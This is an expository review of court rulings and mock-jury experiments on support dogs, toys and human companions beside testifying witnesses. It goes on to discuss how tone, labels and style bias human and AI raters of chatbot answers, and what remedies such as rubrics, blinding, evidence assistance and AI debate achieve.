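Some courts have left it entirely to the defendant to prove that a comfort item swayed the jury. Missouri judges approved teddy bears in 2010 and 2011 because nothing suggested that the prosecution had used them to win sympathy, and nobody had mentioned them in front of the jury. A Texas court in 1996 found too little in the record to conclude that a bear had made the jurors more sympathetic. But a transcript records what people say, and jurors sit in silence, so the record would usually look the same even if a bear did affect them. A defendant who has to prove the effect from that record will almost always fail, even if the effect is real.

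### Rose and Ellie

*People v. Tohom* (New York) concerned a 15-year-old girl who accused her father of sexual assault. When her therapist asked about the abuse, she became so anxious that she couldn't finish a sentence. She could talk about it when with Rose, a golden retriever trained to nuzzle people who seem stressed. The defence objected that the dog would arouse the jurors' empathy and distract them from opposing evidence. In 2011 the trial judge allowed Rose, citing a state law on the treatment of child witnesses and an earlier case about a teddy bear. He thought an instruction to the jury could overcome any prejudice.

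The jury convicted Tohom. His lawyer later complained that the girl's contact with Rose had given jurors the unconscious message "that she was under stress because she was telling the truth", Holder reports. In 2013 an appeal court upheld the conviction, quoting the test the U.S. Supreme Court had used in *Flynn*. It held that Tohom had not shown that the dog impaired his right to a fair trial. The court didn't decide whether the prosecution should have had to prove that the girl needed Rose, because the defence had not preserved that point for appeal, according to Ensminger's *Cases and Statutes on the Use of Dogs by Witnesses While Testifying* (2012, updated until 2016).

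The witness in *Dye*, Douglas Lare, was a 56-year-old man with developmental disabilities who functioned at the level of a child aged 6 to 12. He accused Timothy Dye of burgling his flat, and was so frightened afterwards that he fitted three locks and slept with knives in his bedroom. The prosecution asked for Ellie, a golden retriever who lived with the prosecutor, to sit with Lare while he testified. Dye's lawyer said she would not object if Dye could hold his baby while testifying. The judge replied that he was accommodating a disability, and suggested that he might consider allowing the baby if Dye had a similar disability.

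Lare introduced the dog, Ellie, to the jury, fed her treats and used her as a table while he read an exhibit. The judge told the jurors not to "draw any conclusions" from her presence. They convicted Dye of burglary but did not find that Lare was a particularly vulnerable victim, which the prosecution had also alleged. That counts somewhat against the theory that a dog makes jurors see a witness as a victim, but it is one verdict, and nobody knows what the same jury would have decided without the dog.

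Dye argued on appeal that Ellie interfered with his right to confront Lare, invited sympathy, encouraged the jury to infer that Lare was a victim, and gave Lare a reason to favour the prosecution (Washington Court of Appeals, *State of Washington v. Timothy Lee Dye*). The court answered the first argument by noting that Dye's lawyer had questioned Lare at length and exposed memory problems and several inconsistencies, according to a summary published by CALiO. She could also have asked whether the dog had made Lare biased or suggestible, as Lewis & Clark Law School (2012) notes. This is a good answer to the claim that Ellie shielded Lare from questions, but it doesn't deal with sympathy, which a juror can feel during even the toughest cross-examination.

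The Washington Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction, The Columbian reported. The court accepted part of the defence's case, holding that when a special procedure affects constitutional rights, the prosecution has to show that the witness needs it, and the defendant doesn't have to prove harm. In practice, the requirement was easy to meet. The trial judge had never expressly found that Lare couldn't testify without Ellie, but the Supreme Court accepted an implied finding based on his anxiety, trauma and disability.

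### Who has to show what

Courts still disagree about the burden of proof. The table draws on the surveys by the Washington Supreme Court and Ensminger and, for Pennsylvania, on the ABA Journal. The Delaware ruling and the older Hawaii ruling concern special measures for witnesses in general.

| State | Source of the rule | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | *Gomez* (2011) | Prosecution shows "substantial need" |
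| Hawaii | *Palabay* (1992); statute on dogs (2016) | "Compelling necessity" |
| Washington | *Dye* (2013) | Prosecution shows need, under a lighter test |
| Pennsylvania | *Purnell* (2021) | Judge weighs help to the witness against possible prejudice |
| Connecticut | *Devon D.* (2016) | Dog will help the witness testify truthfully and reliably |
| California | *Chenault* (2014) | Dog will help the witness; no proof of individual need |
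| Michigan | *Johnson* (2016) | No finding of need required |
| Missouri | *Powell* (2010) and *Dickson* (2011), on toys | Defendant shows prejudice or impropriety |

A demanding test of need limits how often jurors see a dog, but it doesn't make the dog less persuasive when they do. It may even strengthen the inference the defence fears, because if only badly frightened witnesses can have dogs, a juror who knows the rule learns more from seeing one. Making dogs available to every witness would weaken that signal. A Tennessee judge took roughly this approach in *Reyes* (2016), allowing a dog called Murch provided any witness for either side could use him.

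Other safeguards are meant to hide the dog or its connection with the prosecution. Arkansas requires the handler to bring the dog to the stand while the jury is out, and lets lawyers ask prospective jurors how a dog might affect them. In an Ohio case, the dog could not wear anything identifying the prosecutor's office, and its handler had to cover her office shirt. Arizona requires an instruction to the jury. However, telling jurors to ignore a dog they can't see undermines the concealment by revealing the dog's presence.

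The appeal in *People v. Dawson* settled little. Jermaine Dawson stood trial in Los Angeles for sexually abusing his stepson and stepdaughter, who were both adults by then. California law lets a witness have a therapy or facility dog with the court's approval. Dawson's lawyer did not object to a dog as long as it qualified, but he did object to a victim advocate also sitting with the witness. Rubin (2024) reports in *Child Sexual Abuse Victim May Testify With Service Dog and Victim Advocate* that Dawson argued the law on dogs was unconstitutional because a witness's reliance on the animal gives her testimony a "false aura of veracity".

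The Court of Appeal rejected this in October 2024. It held that the dog had not affected Dawson's substantial rights and that he had no evidence that the advocate had interfered with anyone's testimony. Rubin describes no special safeguard beyond the dog's qualifications and the judge's approval. The opinion is unpublished, so lawyers in California generally can't cite it as precedent.

### Why the appeals look one-sided

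McDermott and colleagues found that every appellate decision they could locate had upheld the use of dogs. The closest to an exception was *Devon D.* in Connecticut, where an intermediate court sided with the defendant, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2016.

That record makes judges seem to agree more than they do. Some trial judges refuse dogs, but a defendant who wins that argument has no reason to appeal it, and the prosecution generally can't appeal an acquittal. Ivy Jacobsen, a Washington teenager, testified against her father without dogs beside her. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the judge kept them off the witness stand after the defence objected, though they sat with her in interviews and hallways. Two juries failed to agree before a third convicted her father.

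Appeal courts also review these decisions leniently. They ask whether the trial judge abused his or her discretion, which means making a choice that no reasonable judge could make on the facts and the law. An appeal court can therefore uphold a decision to allow a dog without finding that the dog had no effect. In *State v. Lacey* (2018), an Ohio court accepted that there might be some bias but thought sparing the witness stress mattered more.

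In a 2020 survey by the National Judicial College, nearly 89 per cent of 881 judges favoured facility dogs. Defence lawyers have been just as sure that dogs win sympathy. Both groups have relied mostly on intuition rather than evidence. Researchers have tested the effect of dogs on *mock jurors*, people who read or watch an invented trial and give a verdict. In the first of these experiments, the dog made no difference, which surprised the researchers.

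### AI-generated speakers

A doll or a dog sits beside the person who gives evidence, but in 2025 two American courts faced AI-generated speakers that addressed them directly.

In May 2025, Arizona judge Todd Lang sentenced the man who had killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting. Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness with his face and voice addressed the court and spoke of forgiveness, using words his sister had written. Lang praised the video and imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested. No jury was involved because the trial was over, but a face can move a judge too. Lang had also heard from the family directly, so it is unclear how much the video influenced the sentence. A study could isolate the effect of the face and voice by comparing the video with the sister reading the same script aloud in her own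 voice.

Two months earlier, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, got permission to play a video to a New York appeals court. The speaker was a younger man whom Dewald had generated with AI. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels had the video stopped within seconds of learning this and rebuked Dewald for not telling the court beforehand. He then made the argument himself. She objected to the deception, so she did not have to decide whether a polished avatar would have made his case seem stronger than it was.

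## Do support dogs, toys and companions sway mock jurors?

Psychologists who study juries call anything that sways a verdict without being legally relevant an *extralegal factor*, the courtroom equivalent of a non-evidentiary cue. *Sexual Victimization and Legal-Decision Making* (Burke, Golding and Neuschatz, 2025) reviews several that have influenced mock jurors in cases of child sexual assault and rape. A dog beside the witness seems likely to sway jurors too. Appeal courts had been ruling on the practice for years before *Facility Dogs in the Courtroom* (Burd and McQuiston, 2019) reported two experiments that tested its effect.

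### The same testimony with a dog, a bear or neither

For the first experiment, Burd and McQuiston recruited 307 people in the United States online, paid them $2.50 each and gave them a summary and partial transcript of an invented trial. Prosecutors accused a man of molesting his six-year-old granddaughter. He denied it and claimed that her mother had manipulated the children. Half the participants read testimony from the girl herself, and half read testimony from her seven-year-old sister, who said she had seen the abuse. The two accounts were the same except that one was in the first person and the other in the third. Each transcript included three photographs of a girl with a dog, with a teddy bear or with neither.

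The companion made no significant difference to the child's credibility (p = 0.47), the verdict (p = 0.95) or the sentence chosen by jurors who convicted (p = 0.91), and it didn't matter which girl had it. Burd and McQuiston had expected the dog to make the victim seem more badly harmed, and so make jurors harsher towards her grandfather, when it was beside her but not when it was beside her sister. Jurors who found the child more credible were much more likely to convict, so a dog that made her more credible would probably have led to more guilty votes.

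Under the elaboration likelihood model, a dog that works as a peripheral cue should mainly sway people who dislike effortful thinking. Burd and McQuiston measured each juror's *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. The companion's effect on credibility depended on both this trait and which girl was testifying (p = 0.03). But when they split the jurors into a high half and a low half, the companion made no significant difference in either. A single p-value of 0.03 among the paper's many tests is weak support for the model.

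### Were teddy bears prejudicial?

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes teddy bears as prejudicial to defendants in this experiment. The claim comes from a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case disgust. Jurors who saw the bear reported 0.72 points more disgust than those who saw the dog, on a nine-point scale (p = 0.05). Each extra point of disgust went with an increase of 0.27 in the log-odds of a guilty verdict. The indirect effect is the product of the two:

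0.72 × 0.27 ≈ 0.19

An increase of 0.19 in the log-odds would raise a 50 per cent chance of conviction to about 55 per cent. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.48, so it only just excludes zero.

Verdicts did not differ significantly between the bear and the dog. The experiment randomly assigned the bear but not the disgust, so the verdict may have caused the disgust, since a juror who has concluded that a man molested his granddaughter has good reason to feel disgusted. The reported comparison is between the bear and the dog, not between the bear and no companion, so the same figures could also suggest that a dog helps the defendant by making jurors less disgusted, as Burd and McQuiston point out.

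They suggest that jurors assumed the bear was the girl's own, which made her seem more childlike and vulnerable, but knew that the dog wasn't hers. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary who owned the bear.

### A second crime and a warning from the judge

The second experiment used 210 students at an American liberal arts college. Some read the same molestation case. Others read about a stranger who grabbed a six-year-old's arm in a petrol-station shop and demanded the $60 her mother had given her. The victim was the only child to testify. When she had a dog or a bear, the judge told jurors to disregard it, once after the opening statements and again at the end. Burd and McQuiston predicted that the bear would sway jurors towards the child more than the dog would, especially in the robbery case. They reasoned that feelings about molestation might already be too strong for a toy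 to add much.

Neither companion significantly affected verdicts, confidence, sentences, belief that a crime had happened, or opinions of the child. Nor did either significantly affect sympathy for the child or opinions of the defendant, including disgust towards him, so the bear's possible indirect effect on convictions did not reappear. However, the wording of the disgust question had changed. In the first experiment, it was about jurors' own emotions and did not name the defendant.

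The choice of crime did affect the answers, which shows that the questions could detect a difference. The average sentence was 6.9 years for molestation and 2.8 for robbery. Jurors were more certain that the robbery had happened than that the molestation had, but they were less likely to convict the man accused of robbery. His defence was that the girl had identified the wrong person, so a juror could believe her account of the robbery and still acquit him.

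Only jurors who saw a dog or a bear received the warning, since the others had nothing to disregard. If the dog won sympathy and the warning removed it, the results would look the same as if neither had any effect. Including a group that saw the dog without the warning would have helped tell these explanations apart.

### How large a bias could these experiments miss?

The table gives the smallest difference between two groups that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The middle column applies to ratings such as credibility and shows differences in standard deviations. The last column applies to verdicts when about half the jurors convict.

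| People per group | Difference in ratings | Difference in guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (second experiment) | 0.47 | 24 points |
| 102 (first experiment) | 0.39 | 20 points |
| 172 (both combined) | 0.30 | 15 points |
| 390 | 0.20 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 0.10 | 5 points |

If a dog raised the conviction rate from 40 to 50 per cent, the first experiment would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Combining the experiments would raise that chance, although they used different participants, crimes and instructions.

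Once the results are in, the margin of error is more informative than power, which describes what a study could be expected to find before it began. If half the jurors convicted in each of two groups of 102, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 14 percentage points either side of zero. An equivalence test with a limit of 10 points would fail. The first experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on verdicts, but not against a moderate one.

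A moderate effect could still matter in court because a jury combines several votes. Suppose each of 12 jurors independently has a 50 per cent chance of favouring conviction on the first ballot, before they talk. The chance that at least seven do is about 39 per cent. If a dog raised each juror's chance to 55 per cent, the chance of a majority for conviction would rise by 14 points, to about 53 per cent. Detecting the five-point effect on individual jurors would take more than 3,000 mock jurors.

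### What the transcript leaves out

Burd and McQuiston left out cross-examination because an attack on the child's account might have obscured any effect of the dog. In a real trial, the dog might also change the cross-examination. A defence lawyer might be gentler with a girl who has a dog beside her, or more aggressive to counter jurors' sympathy.

Still photographs can't show how a dog behaves, either. The defence in *Tohom* complained that Rose nudged the girl when she hesitated, and jurors might read more into a nudge like that than into a picture of a dog. An older review that Burd and McQuiston cite suggests that mock jurors usually respond much the same way to transcripts and videos, but the review was not about dogs.

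Their participants also decided alone, and the child's words never changed, whereas a real dog may affect what a child says. Burd and McQuiston cite a 2015 study by Holton, in which children disclosed abuse in 81.8 per cent of substantiated cases when they had a therapy dog and in 33.7 per cent when they didn't. Unless the children were randomly assigned to have a dog or not, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

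### An adult beside the child

A human companion had a clearer effect than the dog or the bear, and it worked against the child. In *Support Person Presence and Child Victim Testimony*, McAuliff, Lapin and Michel (2015) showed 200 jury-eligible people a video of an 11-year-old girl testifying about sexual abuse. Half saw her alone and half saw her with a woman seated next to her. Those who saw the woman found the girl less accurate and less trustworthy, and thought the defendant less likely to be guilty. They also believed the woman had probably coached her.

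*Supporting children in US legal proceedings* (McAuliff, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013) reports a national survey of assistants who work with victims and witnesses. They generally believed that support persons make children more credible, though this depended on the child's age, the type of case and who gave the support. They also thought that a support person at trial probably doesn't prejudice jurors against the defendant. The later experiment contradicts the first belief but is consistent with the second, since the support person's presence helped the defendant.

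One explanation is that jurors expect an abused child to behave a certain way and distrust a child who doesn't. *Do jurors get what they expect?* reports a survey of 261 people who had turned up for jury duty. They expected a child who testified in the traditional way, live in court, to be more nervous and tearful. In the 2015 experiment, the girl's behaviour differed more from what viewers expected when the woman sat beside her, and viewers who noticed a larger difference found her less believable.

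This mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one about disgust, because viewers who already doubted the girl may have found her behaviour odder. But the support person did change the overall judgements, so here there was a difference to explain. McAuliff and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The video showed only one girl and one woman, and another pair might have made a different impression.

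### Mixed results with animals

An Australian court noted in 2016 that jurors can't suspect a dog of telling a child what to say, as they might a human companion. One worry that McDermott and colleagues listed is that jurors might still suspect other people of having prepared a witness who seems unusually calm beside her dog.

Australian research suggests that a dog can lower a witness's credibility. *Submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission*, by Van Golde, Cullen and colleagues, summarises two jury simulations about sexual assault. In the first, mock jurors thought an 18-year-old woman had poorer emotional wellbeing when she testified with a support person, but they thought she was just as accurate, and their ratings of guilt did not change. In the second, mock jurors thought both an 8-year-old and an 18-year-old were less accurate when they testified with a dog than with a support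 person or alone.

The second simulation also reversed the earlier result on wellbeing, as witnesses with either kind of companion seemed better off than witnesses alone. The submission gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and does not mention verdicts in the second simulation. Van Golde and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and were still preparing the second simulation for publication. Van Golde, Zhang and colleagues (2023) registered a study plan, *Juror perceptions of witnesses with a support animal or support person in court*, that uses an animated video of a witness with a dog, a person or neither. Animation should make it easy to add or remove the companion without changing the witness's voice or movements.

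Other experiments have found little or no effect on credibility. *Social cognitive explanations for juror's reactions to child witness' use of trial aids* (McDermott, 2022) began with interviews about dogs in public places. The interviewees expected jurors to have neutral or positive impressions of a witness who had a dog or a stuffed animal. McDermott then ran a simulated trial that varied the witness's aid and her demeanour. Participants viewed her positively in every condition.

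A neutral demeanour had no direct effect, but it departed slightly more from what participants expected, and those who noticed a departure viewed the witness less favourably. Jurors who accepted more *rape myths* (false beliefs such as that a real victim always resists) viewed the witness less favourably and the defendant more favourably. More empathetic jurors tended to do the opposite.

A master's thesis by Mickelson Hendrickson (2018), *Juror Perceptions Of Child Witness Testimonial Aids*, has the result closest to what defence lawyers fear. Participants read one of six interviews with a child, which differed in the child's age and the type of help. They were more likely to find the defendant guilty when the child had an emotional support animal than in a version that used hearsay, although the child's credibility did not differ. Hearsay usually means an adult repeats in court what the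 child said elsewhere. Jurors may give less weight to a second-hand account, so the difference in verdicts isn't clear evidence that the animal won sympathy.

### Four juries that deliberated

Islam (2024) filmed actors in a mock trial for *Investigating the Impact of Facility and other Specialist Dogs*, a doctoral thesis at Canterbury Christ Church University in England. In the film, a teenage girl accused her uncle of touching her sexually, and he said he had been helping her clean up spilt juice. The girl appeared either with a dog or without one, and the judge either told jurors to draw no conclusions from the dog or never mentioned it. The mock jurors voted individually, deliberated for 25 minutes and voted again.

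| Jury | Jurors | Guilty votes before | Guilty votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog, no instruction | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Dog out of sight, instruction | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog visible, no instruction | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog visible, instruction | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Before deliberation, 4 of the 13 jurors who had seen the dog voted guilty (31 per cent), compared with 10 of the 19 who had not (53 per cent). With so few people, the margin of error on that 22-point difference is about 34 points. After deliberation, the rates were 31 and 32 per cent.

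Each condition had only one jury. Once jurors have talked, their votes are no longer independent, and one forceful person could account for the whole difference between two conditions. The same problem affects Islam's count of what jurors said. Statements in favour of the girl made up 30 per cent of the discussion in the first jury, 25 in the second, 11 in the third and 7 in the fourth. The test that found this pattern highly significant treated each statement as independent, although people in a conversation respond to one another.

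No juror mentioned the dog during deliberation. When Islam asked jurors whether it had biased them, the average answer was exactly neutral. Such self-reports are weak evidence, as the study of students who watched the warm and cold teacher showed. Jurors' political views were much more strongly linked to their opinions of the case than the dog was, accounting for about half the variation before deliberation.

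The thesis concludes that a dog's influence on juries is "negligible", but its data are too sparse to support that. Islam had predicted no difference between the groups, and a study of 32 people will usually fail to find one whether or not it exists. The thesis does show that deliberation can change many votes. In the second jury, guilty votes fell from five to one in less than half an hour.

### Instructions to disregard a cue

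Judges often rely on an instruction to jurors to remove any prejudice. Psychologists have studied this more closely for a witness's visible emotion than for support dogs. In *Mock Juror Perceptions of a Male or Female Adult Rape Victim Crying*, Pals, Levi and colleagues had 240 people judge a case in which a rape victim either cried while testifying or did not. Crying led to judgements more favourable to the victim.

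Islam describes a 2009 experiment by Bollingmo and others in which jurors also found a victim more credible when she showed more emotion. The bias was smaller when jurors were warned not to judge credibility by emotional expression than when they were told that her expression was a sign of credibility. Some of that difference may come from the second instruction making the bias worse, so measuring how much the warning helps would require a comparison with no instruction.

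*The effect of trauma education judicial instructions on decisions about complainant credibility* describes a preregistered experiment that independently varied the complainant's emotion and the type of instruction. This design can help show whether teaching jurors about trauma corrects a bias or only makes them more sympathetic to complainants. Correcting a bias should shrink the credibility gap between distressed and composed complainants, whereas added sympathy should make both more credible and leave the gap unchanged. Averaging across the complainant's demeanour would make added sympathy look like a corrected bias.

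Giving jurors information can work differently from telling them to ignore something. Islam cites two experiments, published in 2010 and 2022, in which instructions about child sexual abuse corrected jurors' misconceptions and made the complainant more credible, but did not directly change verdicts. Timing may also matter. *Inoculation in the Courtroom* (2026) randomly varied when 250 Australians in a mock rape trial received a judge's direction meant to counter the belief that a genuine victim always resists. The study is based on the theory that people resist a misleading idea better if they are warned about it first.

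A judge can only warn jurors about a support dog by asking them to ignore it, which may draw their attention to it. A warning about rape myths doesn't have this problem, because the judge can tell jurors something true and useful about how victims behave.

### What carries over to people who rate AI

A mock trial can keep the testimony the same and change only what accompanies it, as experiments on AI answers do with a face, a voice or a label. Such experiments are worth running because practitioners' expectations may be wrong. Mock-trial studies have found little support for defence lawyers' confident belief that a dog would win sympathy. The best evidence suggests that having an adult at her side works against a child witness, though victim assistants believed it would help.

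Because a cue can backfire, researchers should test for effects in both directions. One user might find a chatbot's sympathy kind while another finds it manipulative, just as some viewers thought the woman beside the witness looked like a coach. If these reactions cancelled out, the average rating would stay the same even though the cue had changed many individual ratings.

The grandfather in the invented trial is neither guilty nor innocent, so nobody can count a conviction as a mistake. A mock trial of this kind can show whether a dog makes jurors more or less willing to convict, but not whether it makes them worse at telling true testimony from false. Researchers who give raters AI answers with known errors can measure both how a cue shifts ratings and whether it makes raters worse at spotting the errors.

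A support dog is also separate from the witness, so jurors can like the dog and still doubt her. A chatbot's friendly manner seems to come from the same source as its claims, so raters who like the manner may more easily come to believe the claims. An avatar falls in between, because it seems to be the speaker but a developer can remove it without changing the text. The failure to find an effect of dogs is therefore only weak evidence that warm or confident wording doesn't bias raters.

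Jurors must also defend their views to one another, while AI raters usually work alone and their votes go straight into an average. Discussion might expose a weak reason for trusting an answer, or it might let one confident rater persuade the rest.

The largest difference between jurors and AI raters is that ratings can train the model being judged, whereas a verdict doesn't train the witness. A preference of two or three points would be far too small for any of these jury experiments to detect, but in training it could affect every later answer.

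## What reduces the bias, and what does it cost?

Developers can try to reduce a bias before, during or after rating. A remedy that makes people doubt wrong answers may make them doubt right ones just as much. Opening an answer with "I'm not sure" had roughly this effect in the experiment with medical questions. Developers who want more accurate models need raters who are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and stricter raters aren't necessarily better at this.

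### Rewriting every answer in one style

If a language model rewrites all the answers in the same style before raters see them, no answer can get a higher rating for being warmer. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a person or an AI contributed the ideas in a peer review, uses a strict version of this rewriting. Under one set of instructions, the model must preserve the content of each sentence but remove first-person wording, emphatic adjectives and "modal hedges" such as "may" and "might". A second set permits only statements of fact, so a suggestion to add ablations (tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes) becomes "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper."

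These instructions may suit a study of authorship, but they would be risky for factual answers, where an honest hedge is part of the content. "This drug may interact with warfarin" would become "This drug interacts with warfarin", which could be false even if the original was true. If a rater then correctly marked the new sentence wrong, the verdict would count against an answer that was right. Deleting hedges also makes every answer sound confident, and raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed the most errors in answers that sounded confident. A safer instruction would be to remove greetings, praise and emojis but keep every expression of doubt.

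*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested a shared style on AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in an attractive style and again in a humorous one. With the attractive style, measured self-preference fell to 1.4 per cent for one model and 7.2 per cent for the other. With the humorous style, it fell to 1.2 and 5.9 per cent. Some favouritism remained, perhaps because the judges also preferred their own content. A shared style can therefore reduce bias even if the style isn't neutral, but this experiment had no human raters. Even if the method worked on people, it would only remove an unfair advantage and wouldn't help them find errors.

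Developers can also make answers equally long. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that shortening answers makes readers stricter but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It can also remove needed detail. Suppose one answer about a medicine lists four dangerous interactions and another lists one. Trimming both to 50 words may delete three of the first answer's warnings, leaving raters unable to tell the thorough answer from the careless one. Style control on leaderboards doesn't change the text but carries a similar risk.

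### Hiding names and labels

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

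Before starting the three tasks, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap had narrowed by the end but not closed. The quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5, depended on which model people had really used, not on how it had been described. How well people did didn't predict how their impressions changed, but whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had come to feel working with it did.

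Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models. This conclusion goes beyond their experiment, because participants rated one model they had been using and never chose between two answers. Chatbot Arena also hides the models' names until after the vote. The result applies more to customer surveys and to ratings that companies collect inside products with famous names.

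Hiding the source makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't obviously help raters tell good answers from bad ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that readers judge content as less accurate when it carries an AI label, so removing the label would presumably make them more lenient again. The source's name can also be useful evidence. Someone who knows that a model is often wrong about medicine has good reason to check its medical answers more carefully, and blinding keeps them from using that knowledge.

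Partial blinding can create a new bias. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work in which people found unlabelled items more credible when other items carried a warning, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. In another study it describes, an AI label reduced trust in Airbnb profiles only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

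Raters also use style to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected that comments labelled as human came from an AI because they were so polished. Others thought that comments labelled as AI came from a person because they contained typos or emotional language. Raters who see no label can make the same guesses, so hiding names works best with some control of style.

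### Separate questions and rubrics

Asking "Is this accurate?" separately from "Do you like it?" may reduce the bias, but it does not remove it. In the original experiment, raters missed errors in assertive answers even though a separate question asked them about factual errors. The experiment did not compare how strongly tone affected raters with and without that question, so it does not show whether the question helped. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, suggests fair pay, careful training, precise definitions and a diverse group of raters, but did not test these measures and suspects they would not fully solve the problem.

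A *rubric* lists the criteria a good answer should meet or the specific points it should include. It directs raters to the content, which should reduce the influence of their general impression. Most of the recent tests of rubrics involve AI judges. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts compared answers to scholarly questions and agreed with one another about 84 per cent of the time. The best AI judge fell 12.7 percentage points short of that without rubrics and 9.6 points short with them.

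Clearer rubrics can also produce agreement without accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarifies a rubric without using human ratings. AI judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. The same could happen among human raters, because people who all like confident prose will agree in overrating a confident wrong answer.

A rubric has drawbacks even when it works. Someone has to write it, and an answer gets no credit for a good point the rubric leaves out. A rubric can also change what raters value, as seems to have happened when Hosking and colleagues gave one group a list of errors to check.

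### Practice, votes and expertise

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of helping human raters at Google DeepMind judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The raters researched the sentences online. Using single sentences rather than whole answers made it easier to establish the correct verdicts in advance.

In the first wave, 475 people judged 1,918 sentences without help and were right 75.1 per cent of the time. In a later wave, raters from the same pool, who had more practice by then, were right 82.7 per cent of the time. The researchers did not randomly assign practice, so some of the gain could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

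In the first wave, taking a majority vote among about five raters per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1 to 80.6 per cent. Voting is a simple way to correct careless mistakes, but it multiplies the cost of each label. It also doesn't correct a bias that most raters share. If six in ten people would accept the same confidently stated error, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

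Domain experts can check content directly, so they should rely less on tone. But when Peer and Babad repeated the Dr Fox study decades later, graduate students who had studied game theory still rated the film well. Experts are also expensive, and they may like jargon that confuses ordinary users. The experts in *ResearchQA* disagreed in about one comparison in six, so their preferences are not a perfect standard. This evidence doesn't show how much less a confident tone sways experts than other raters.

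### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues also built an AI assistant to help raters. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 per cent of the time. The table shows how often raters were right.

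| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unassisted |
| Cases for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped them most when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong. Search results with quotations helped when the AI was right, did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and were the only kind of assistance that significantly raised accuracy overall. Raters apparently benefited more from material to think about than from being given a conclusion.

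It is less certain that the evidence improved discrimination. The table divides the sentences by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was true. If most of the 280 sentences were false, raters who had only become stricter would also have scored higher. The researchers also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so the quotations may have helped partly by getting hesitant raters to choose an answer. There is a similar doubt about the compulsory verification button in the health-chatbot experiment, because that chatbot gave only false information.

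The assistance worked best when the AI and people split the work. The AI alone was 87.7 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when the AI rated only the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of unassisted people decided the rest, and to 91.3 per cent when those people were given search results and quotations.

However, in the later wave, quotations no longer helped the more practised raters, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no assistance. A company that adopts such a tool would therefore have to keep testing it. The experiment didn't vary tone, so it doesn't show whether evidence makes people less susceptible to a confident or friendly manner.

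### Letting two AIs argue

A single AI critic may itself persuade raters by sounding confident. In *debate*, two AIs defend opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and choose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

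With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). The gain from debate can't be due to people judging more harshly, because they had to accept one of the two statements.

The gain is still modest. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, and the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the group's accuracy after debate may have been little better than chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value for that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was 1.0. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting gave a better result, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

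Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues found no benefit for people from their version of debate (the last row of the table). Their raters saw only one round and could search the web themselves, either of which might explain the difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a balanced set of true and false claims about COVID-19, a design that would help settle such questions because judges can't improve their accuracy by doubting everything. The main drawback of debate is the time it takes, since a rater may have to read 600 words of argument to judge one sentence.

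### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers often screen raters before using their work. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful behaviour in AI reasoning, researchers kept the 8 of 12 candidates who scored above 60 per cent on a test. Agreement within the two groups of four was 0.74 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The researchers had no unscreened group for comparison, so these figures don't show how much the test helped.

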